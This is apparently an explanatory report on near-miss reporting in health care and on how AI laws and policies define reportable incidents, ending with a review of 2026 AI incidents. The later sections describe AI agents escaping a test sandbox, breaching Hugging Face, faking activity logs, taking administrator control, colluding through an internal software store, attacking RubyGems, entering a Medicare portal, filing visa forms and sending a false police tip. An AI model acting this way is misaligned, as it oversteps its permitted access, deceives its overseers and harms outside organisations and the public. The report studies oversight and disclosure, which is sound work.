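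Some health workers don't recognise near misses. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine Korean nurses, who described a weak awareness of near misses and confusion about how to report them. *The association between attendings’ feedback and residents’ reporting of near-misses* cites findings that a clear majority of trainee doctors in the United States do not report near misses because they do not know what one is. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, found no clear agreement on the definition among experts, who included health workers, regulators and people from other industries.

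As with other incident reports, the skewed sample matters more for counting problems than for discovering them. Trends are even harder to interpret for near misses than for harmful events. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) considers two explanations for a rise in near-miss reports, worse care and fuller reporting. A rise can also mean that staff are catching more errors that used to reach patients, which is good news even if reporting habits haven't changed. As'ad proposes using rates and statistical control charts instead of raw counts. These would help separate real changes from random variation, but not distinguish between the three explanations.

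Software could produce a fairer sample of some kinds of near miss. A prescribing system can log every order that a doctor enters and cancels within a few minutes, whether or not the doctor considers it an incident. The log won't show why the doctor cancelled the order, so someone still has to ask them.

### When a near miss makes people feel safe

Experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) suggest that near misses can make people less alert to danger, whereas Barach and Small thought they would keep people alert. Participants first assessed a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, in a near miss or in failure. They tended to judge the near miss as a success, although only luck had separated it from a failure.

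In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on how likely a failure was. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and its members made riskier choices than the other group. They already knew the odds, so the paragraph gave them little reason to change their estimate. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to people feeling less at risk after they come through a danger unharmed, regardless of the odds.

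Outside an experiment, people seldom know the odds of harm, so a near miss is some evidence that those odds are low, but weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a ward has had ten mix-ups with lookalike tablets and none caused harm. It is then very unlikely that half of such mix-ups cause harm. But if one in ten does, ten mix-ups would still pass without harm about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

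The effect also depends on how people describe the event to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people to make decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The evidence from real evacuations is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which missed South Carolina after people had evacuated. The study found no "cry wolf" effect when the second one approached.

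These experiments test how people respond to a near miss, not whether an organisation should collect reports of them, but they do bear on the feedback it gives staff. If a bulletin congratulates a nurse on catching a tenfold overdose, readers may think that the system works. It would be safer to add what the dose would have done and how close the nurse came to giving it. The experiments also concern escapes by luck, whereas many hospital near misses end because somebody noticed the error. Readers need to know whether luck or a check prevented the harm, because a pharmacist who checks every prescription will probably catch the next error too, while they can't rely on being lucky again.

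### Does near-miss reporting reduce harm?

Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, set out to learn how health care could make better use of near misses and ended up asking whether it should use them at all. Woodier reviewed 125 articles on health care and 108 on other safety-critical industries, all published between 2000 and 2022, and interviewed 17 patient safety leads in England and 35 people in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power.

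Woodier found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence that it had improved safety in the other industries. Writers in both fields usually assumed a benefit, or inferred one from the idea that near misses and harmful incidents share causes, which nobody had validated for the different types of near miss in health care. English hospitals gave near misses little attention compared with other incidents, so they had hardly tested the theory.

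Good evidence on whether near-miss reporting works would be hard to get, so a lack of evidence doesn't show that it fails. Wright explains that a company that acts on reports is usually changing several other things at the same time, and nobody knows how long each change takes to have an effect. The harm is also rare. If a hospital has two deaths a year from a certain kind of error and near-miss reports help it prevent one of them, it could take many years to distinguish the improvement from chance. Researchers could more easily check intermediate steps, such as how many hazards a hospital first discovered through a near miss and how many of those it then removed.

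Woodier still sees near misses as one useful source of information among several in a wider safety management system. In *Improving healthcare-system safety through near misses*, Woodier, Burnett and colleagues also question the value of near misses on their own and the common belief that other industries have perfected safety.

### What aviation's system shows

Much of the belief that near misses are worth reporting rests on aviation. *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (2015) presents aviation's routine analysis of near misses as a model for hospitals. The best-known example is NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which held more than 500,000 reports by 2000, according to Barach and Small. A pilot who reports within ten days may qualify for limited immunity from penalties, unless the offence is criminal. The system keeps every report in full and publishes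 anonymous excerpts in a newsletter, *Callback*.

Barach and Small's account is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the system and gain something from it. Reporting fell noticeably when trust between the parties weakened. Barach and Small also credit near-miss data with helping to redesign aircraft, airports, air traffic control and pilot training.

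The evidence that the reports explain aviation's low accident rate is much weaker. The people who ran such systems told Barach and Small that the benefits exceeded the costs, but they were not neutral, and much of their evidence was anecdotal. Flying also became safer over the same decades for other reasons, including better engines, simulators and collision warnings. Investigators also examined accidents thoroughly, and Barach and Small describe those investigations and the confidential reports as complementary. Nobody can tell from this history how many crashes the reports prevented.

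The number of reports is also a poor measure of success, partly because immunity gives everyone involved in an event a reason to report it. Two pilots and a controller could each report the same event. Wright advised against automatic immunity for this reason and preferred confidentiality without it. If the purpose of reporting is to learn, duplicates seem worth accepting to get accounts that might otherwise never be filed, as long as nobody treats the total as a count of near misses.

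A hospital that copied aviation's reporting form and confidentiality would still lack much of the system around them. Vincent (2007), in *Incident reporting and patient safety*, considers comparisons between health care and aviation often overstated. An airline can warn every operator of an aircraft type about a faulty part, because the aircraft are nearly identical. Hospitals differ in equipment, staff and routines, so a lesson from one may need a lot of adapting before it fits another.

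### Sorting 10,000 reports

Much of the dispute comes down to whether anybody can find the useful reports among the rest. Suppose that an agency receives 10,000 near-miss reports a year, of which 100 reveal a new hazard. It uses a filter, which could be software or a quick first reading by a clerk. The filter passes on 80 percent of the reports that matter and wrongly passes on 5 percent of the others. Analysts then receive

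100 × 0.80 + 9,900 × 0.05 = 80 + 495 = 575 reports,

of which 80, or 14 percent, matter. At two hours each, the analysts need 1,150 hours instead of 20,000, which is a little over half of one person's working year instead of ten people's. If they had picked 575 reports at random, they would have found about six of the 100.

Six out of seven reports that reach the analysts are still false alarms, even though the filter screens out 95 percent of unimportant reports. There are so many unimportant reports that even a small error rate lets many through. The table shows what happens if the agency changes one thing at a time.

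| Filter and reports | Passed on | Of these, reveal a new hazard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| Wrongly passes on 1% instead of 5% | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| Looser setting: catches 95%, wrongly passes on 15% | 1,580 | 95 | 6% |
| Another 10,000 reports arrive with no new hazards | 1,075 | 80 | 7% |

With the looser setting, analysts find 15 more of the important reports but have to read 1,005 more reports in total, which is about 134 hours of work for each extra find. That is worthwhile if the hazard could kill hundreds of people, but not if it could only delay a dose of vitamins. The last row shows the usual result of a campaign that urges staff to report everything. Nothing gets lost, but the analysts' work nearly doubles for no gain.

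The 20 important reports that the original filter rejects are less worrying if several people report the same hazard, although the filter may reject all their reports for the same reason. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of rejecting each of three reports, it would miss all three less than 1 percent of the time. But the rejections are unlikely to be independent, because a filter trained on past reports will do worst on hazards that don't resemble anything in them.

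The agency will also struggle to notice these losses. The 20 lost reports are among 9,425 rejected ones, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Analysts could instead add invented reports of serious hazards to the real ones and count how many are accepted. This test is quick, but it only covers the kinds of hazard that somebody has already thought of.

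## How do AI laws, official guidance and company policies define a reportable incident?

Binding AI laws mostly define a reportable incident by the harm it caused. US federal guidance and OpenAI's policy define it by what the model did, so they cover many events that hurt nobody, but both are voluntary. The difference matters most for AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that an agent has escaped its controls.

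### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act uses one definition for two reporting duties. Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- somebody's death or serious damage to their health
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
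- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The outcome must already have happened, so hazards and near misses do not count. The definition is broad about causes. If software misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient dies, the event probably qualifies even though the doctor made the final decision. The outcome must also be serious, except that the text sets no severity threshold for breaches of fundamental rights. A recruitment program that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her sex seems to qualify on the wording alone.

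The first duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software and some medical devices. They must notify the national market surveillance authority within 2 days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days of a death, and 15 days of any other serious incident. They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73 has little practical effect so far because it covers only high-risk systems, and an amendment in effect postpones the duty to report incidents involving them. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

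The second duty, in Article 55, already applies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has judged one company's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

The definition fits this second duty awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 binds the companies that supply the models inside them. If a hospital buys a triage tool that a firm built on another company's model, and the tool harms a patient, the model's developer may find out only after the hospital and the firm do.

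Companies can sign a general-purpose AI code of practice to help show that they comply. The code replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of the event.

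The five-day category goes beyond the Act, since a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Under European Commission guidance, serious incidents include such breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. Signatories have undertaken to report serious breaches, but a company that has not signed could argue that it need only report those that lead to one of the listed harms.

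### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Sidhu and colleagues quote four kinds:

1. Somebody accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
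2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 limits the term "catastrophic risk" to certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without human oversight, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

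The theft of a powerful model's weights is therefore not reportable as theft until somebody is hurt. A comparable hospital rule would require reports of stolen morphine only after somebody had overdosed. By the time anyone is hurt, the thief may have copied the weights many times, and the state will have lost the chance to warn others.

Only the deception clause requires no harm, and it is narrow. It does not cover an agent that openly ignores a restriction, or one that lies to a customer rather than to its developer. The exception for evaluations makes sense, because researchers who provoke deception on purpose would otherwise have to report their own experiments. The exception appears not to cover deception that turns up during a test of something else, such as coding ability, but the developer must still decide whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Danish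 nurses make a similar judgement when they decide whether an error could have been fatal, but they can draw on experience of what a tenfold overdose does. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, and a developer has reasons to conclude that the behaviour does not show such a risk.

California's definition restricts which causes count, and the EU's sets a higher threshold for severity, so each covers events that the other leaves out. If ordinary diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the death can be a serious incident in the EU, but it fits none of California's four kinds of incident. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and makes a warehouse robot break a worker's toe, the injury meets California's definition, which does not require a serious injury, but it would probably not count as serious harm to health in the EU.

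Neither law specifies how to count harm that one model causes across many separate cases. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it matters in practice in California because the law there uses the phrase "single incident". If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 60 people in 60 homes, a developer could count this as 60 incidents, each well below the threshold of 50 victims.

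The required report gives only the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but California exempts the reports from public records requests. Reporting is therefore a way to hold developers accountable, although it gives the public little detail.

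New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both use essentially California's definition but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version of New York's law tied reportable incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. With a shared definition, developers avoid the problem US hospitals face when states rewrite the same list in different ways, but any event missing from California's definition will also be missing from the other two.

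### When the deadlines start

The table summarises the EU and state duties.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | In effect postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
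| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary to sign, in use since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York's and Illinois' laws | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | In force from the start of 2027 |

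California's 24-hour limit applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The danger shortens the time limit, but it does not make a near miss reportable if the event falls outside the four kinds of critical safety incident. This follows Sidhu and colleagues' account, which is closer to the statute than Fischer and Presta's description of the limit as applying to "any accident" that poses such a risk.

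Short reporting deadlines also do nothing about slow detection. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police complained of a delay of about two months. A deadline that starts at discovery would have covered only the last few days of that delay. Hospitals, too, often fail to notice reportable harm.

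### Control incidents and control near-misses

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions that do not depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's term.

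An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anybody outside the organisation.

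An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

A near miss in health care is stopped before it reaches a patient, while a control near-miss is stopped before the agent gets past its controls. If an agent escapes a company's sealed test environment and staff shut it down before it leaves the company's own network, the event is a near miss in WHO's sense, because it reached nobody, but a full control incident in the federal sense. If the environment had blocked the attempt, the event would have been a control near-miss. Adding up "near misses" from hospitals and AI developers would therefore combine events stopped at different stages.

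It is unclear how minor an event can be and still count as a control near-miss. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If so, a company that runs thousands of agents could have foreseeable risks of a control incident every day. The guidance limits control incidents with the word "significant" but does not define it. Each organisation sets its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could log the same behaviour and reach very different totals. The agencies list common severity scores as future work.

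Excluding attackers makes the definition depend on cause. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Under the guidance, the resulting actions count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer notes that such an attack and an agent's own escape are very different events, although they can produce similar headlines. That difference is a good reason to separate them in analysis, but separating them in a reporting threshold is harder to justify, because a company that finds its agent sending files to a stranger may need weeks to learn whether a hidden instruction or the agent's own plan was responsible. US hospitals have had similar trouble establishing when an infection began.

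The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident. NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system. An imminent break-in is therefore an incident under that definition, while an imminent loss of control is only a near-miss.

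The NSA's (2026) press release about the guidance describes control incidents imprecisely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. The guidance requires no such impact, and it refers to the operator's controls, not the user's intent. A prompt injection can defeat the user's intent without being a control incident. The wording of the guidance should take precedence, because a company that worked from the press release would leave out escapes that stayed inside its own network and include attacks that the guidance excludes.

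The last three of the ten practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Hoefer writes that the document creates channels for sharing both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. He also warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Congress gave US hospitals a legal privilege to address this fear, but voluntary guidance cannot create one by itself.

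NIST is also working on a broader category of incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It identifies further work, including on information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, so the federal definitions may well change.

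### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The demand uses the word "must" but does not appear to be a legal rule. Stan writes, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules when it first met on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, so this system would include events that the guidance on control incidents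 leaves out. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

Until the government defines an incident, developers have to guess what the demand covers. The hospital evidence suggests that reporting will therefore be uneven, even among companies that want to comply. The government still has some influence over these companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord on controls and audits, which President Trump has called "morally binding".

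### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers misalignment, which broadly means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended. OpenAI released it with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior", a description that does not require harm. In one case, models that were supposed to train separately used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers. In another, models uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user.

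A test based on surprise favours new behaviours. The first model that hides its mistakes is unexpected, but the fiftieth may not be. Such a test suits a reporting system meant for learning, and Denmark's rule for minor events is similar. It is a poor basis for counting incidents, because if OpenAI stopped reporting a behaviour once it became familiar, outsiders could wrongly conclude that the problem had been fixed.

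Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Later, possibly after an initial notice |

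Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay disclosure of the details. An employee who thinks colleagues have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company.

OpenAI's tracks roughly reverse the order in law. The EU and California set their shortest limits for some of the gravest events, while OpenAI expects to take longest over complex cases that affect outsiders. Some of this delay is justified, because publishing details of a security hole before its owner has closed it would help attackers. But OpenAI's deadlines are for publication, and an affected organisation needs to know much sooner than the public does.

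The framework also cannot lead to quick disclosure of an event if nobody flags it. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases to the previous October, almost a year before OpenAI published it.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU code of practice. Both have a point, because the code sets specific deadlines for reporting serious harm and serious security breaches but offers little guidance on cases where a model conceals a mistake and nobody is hurt. OpenAI's framework mostly covers such cases, and the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

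OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. CIO Dive describes the framework as a response to California's law and the EU code. An employee who finds an escaped agent may therefore have to consider two policies with different tests. The choice of policy can determine whether OpenAI reports the event to an authority or only publishes it on its website.

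### Australia and other countries

Australia's government is planning stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). An OpenAI agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its investigation ended.

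That case shows that a better definition of "incident" would not ensure that affected parties are told. California's law and the AI Act send reports to their own authorities, so a developer could comply with both on time without telling the government whose computers its agent had entered. The federal guidance includes coordination with affected parties, but only as a voluntary practice.

Few other governments have binding rules for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rule on illegal content is unusual because it applies even if the content harmed no one. Sidhu and colleagues compared definitions written for policy and found that most, including the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, require actual harm. Researchers' definitions more often include events that could have caused harm.

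### From hazard to grave harm

The table applies the main definitions to one hypothetical agent, which a frontier developer is testing in a sealed environment. The agent acts on its own initiative and does not deceive its developer. If it deceived the developer to get around the controls, and this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, California's law could apply even though nobody was hurt. The table omits the White House's demand because the task force has not defined "incident".

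| What happens | EU rules | California, and from 2027 New York and Illinois | Federal guidance (voluntary) | OpenAI's framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard:** a faulty setting leaves a route to the internet open, and the agent has not found it | No | No | Arguably a control near-miss | No, because the model has done nothing |
| **Near miss:** the agent tries the route, and a filter blocks it | No | No | Control near-miss | Probably, if the attempt was unexpected |
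| **Near miss:** the agent gets out, and staff stop it inside the company's network | Probably not | No | Control incident | Probably |
| **No-harm incident:** the agent enters a hospital's booking system and changes nothing | Not on the Act's wording, but perhaps a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | No | Control incident | Probably, on a slower track |
| **Harmful incident:** the agent deletes a day's bookings, and patients have to wait a week for routine appointments | As above, unless the harm counts as serious | No, because nobody is injured | Control incident | Probably, on a slower track |
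| **Grave harm:** the agent deletes a record of an allergy, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes, as a loss of control that causes death | Control incident | Probably, on a slower track |

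## Which AI incidents of 2026 met the reporting thresholds?

By the end of November 2026, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the reporting threshold in California's law, according to Fischer and Presta. Lawyers disagree on whether the year's most serious incident met the EU's threshold. The federal definition of a control incident fits most of the known cases, but its use is voluntary and it appeared in October, after most of those cases had happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, found that the public had heard about recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

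### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and went looking for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report on the breach that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

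Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent but did not name the agent's owner. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to trace the activity to its own test only after a security alert on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

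OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an internal software store as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the agents, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed this kind of testing two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

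The events behind the June and July alerts would both have met the federal definition of a control incident. If a law had used that definition and California's 15-day limit, a report on the June alert would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the breach, and a report on the July alert by 20 July, a week after the breach ended. With the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have chosen, the reports would have been due by 30 June and 8 July, before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. But a report would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it within days. OpenAI's on-call staff knew more than an agency would have learned from a short notice, and they saw no need to stop the test.

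Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. So outsiders have good evidence about what the agents did, but much less about who at OpenAI knew what in May.

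### RubyGems

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The security company Mend.io reported in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that it had flagged more than 120 malicious packages there on 11 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for about four days (Slashdot, *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign*, 2026). At the time, a board member of the organisation behind RubyGems called the incident a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" (Cybersecurity Help, *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*).

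Three independent researchers were the first to publicly link the attack to OpenAI, on 11 September, four months after it happened. Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their names or in their authors' details, and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI had also already confirmed that agents that had taken over disused wikis were its own, and the packages fetched the same kind of files as those agents, by similar means. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence.

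OpenAI then said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The company was still investigating in mid-September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. The scale is also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the researchers attribute about 2,000 packages to OpenAI's agents. Mend.io counted tens of thousands in the whole attack. Other attackers may have joined in, or the researchers and Mend.io may have counted different things.

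### Four other cases

According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI messaged the government in September. OpenAI must have discovered the breach around August, because it waited about a month after the discovery to send the message. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

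A model that Anthropic was testing had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Hoefer writes that the department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode, and disclosed it publicly in October.

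Philadelphia's police received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model in July. The visa applications and the tip both reached a government, but neither involved hacking. A rule for security breaches would therefore not cover them, although a false report of a killing could send armed officers to someone's home.

### Three delays

A warning can be late because the developer was slow to notice an incident, to tell the people affected, or to tell everyone else. The table separates these steps. "Not given" means the accounts cited above give no date.

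| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, and made the connection on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| RubyGems | From 11 May | Not given | Not before 11 September, according to the researchers | In May, but without the link to OpenAI until 11 September |
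| Medicare portal | June | Around August | September, about a month after discovery | September |
| Gemini and three companies | Not given | Not given | Not given | After nearly two months |
| Visa applications | May and August | Not given | By October | October |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

The longest delay in the Philadelphia case, and probably in the Medicare case too, was between the event and its detection. OpenAI took eight days from 11 July to notice the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face had found and contained by 16 July. But a victim can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it. RubyGems knew within hours that something was wrong, but it could not ask OpenAI to check its agents because it had no reason to suspect them.

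The RubyGems case may also involve a different failure. According to Willison, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach gave it reason to search them, or it found the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped in the first case, because the delay was in detection, but it could have shortened the delay in notification in the second. It is unclear from OpenAI's public statements which happened.

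OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of detection, but took about a month to tell Australia. Publicity might partly explain the difference, since Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was investigating it. A 15-day limit that applied to the Medicare breach and covered notifying the people affected would have cut the Australian delay by about half, but would have made little or no difference in Philadelphia.

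OpenAI published its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after telling Hugging Face. Anthropic published its model's visa applications about five months after the model filed the first ones, and by then it had filed applications in two separate months. Such a delay does little harm to the State Department once it knows, but other developers who run similar tests lose the chance to check whether their models can reach live websites.

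### California's answer on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

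The breach injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so only SB 53's deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and find each element uncertain.

The incident meets this threshold only if the agents deceived their own developer to get around its controls. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report a month later makes the case for deception much stronger. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given California's view 16 days before the report came out.

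The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude deception during the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment, and nothing suggests it was meant to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

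The hardest element to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. An opposing argument could cite OpenAI, which called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that such autonomous hacking represents "a critical shift in the security landscape". The dispute is partly about the baseline for measuring the increase. The breach was alarming compared with what most people believed in June. But if the models could already do this before anyone saw them do it, the breach revealed a risk without adding to it. The word "demonstrates" seems to favour comparing the risk with what people previously believed, though no court has ruled on it.

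Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer has to establish all this before it knows whether it must report, even though the purpose of a report is to find such things out. A company whose incident falls below the threshold is still subject to other laws. California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

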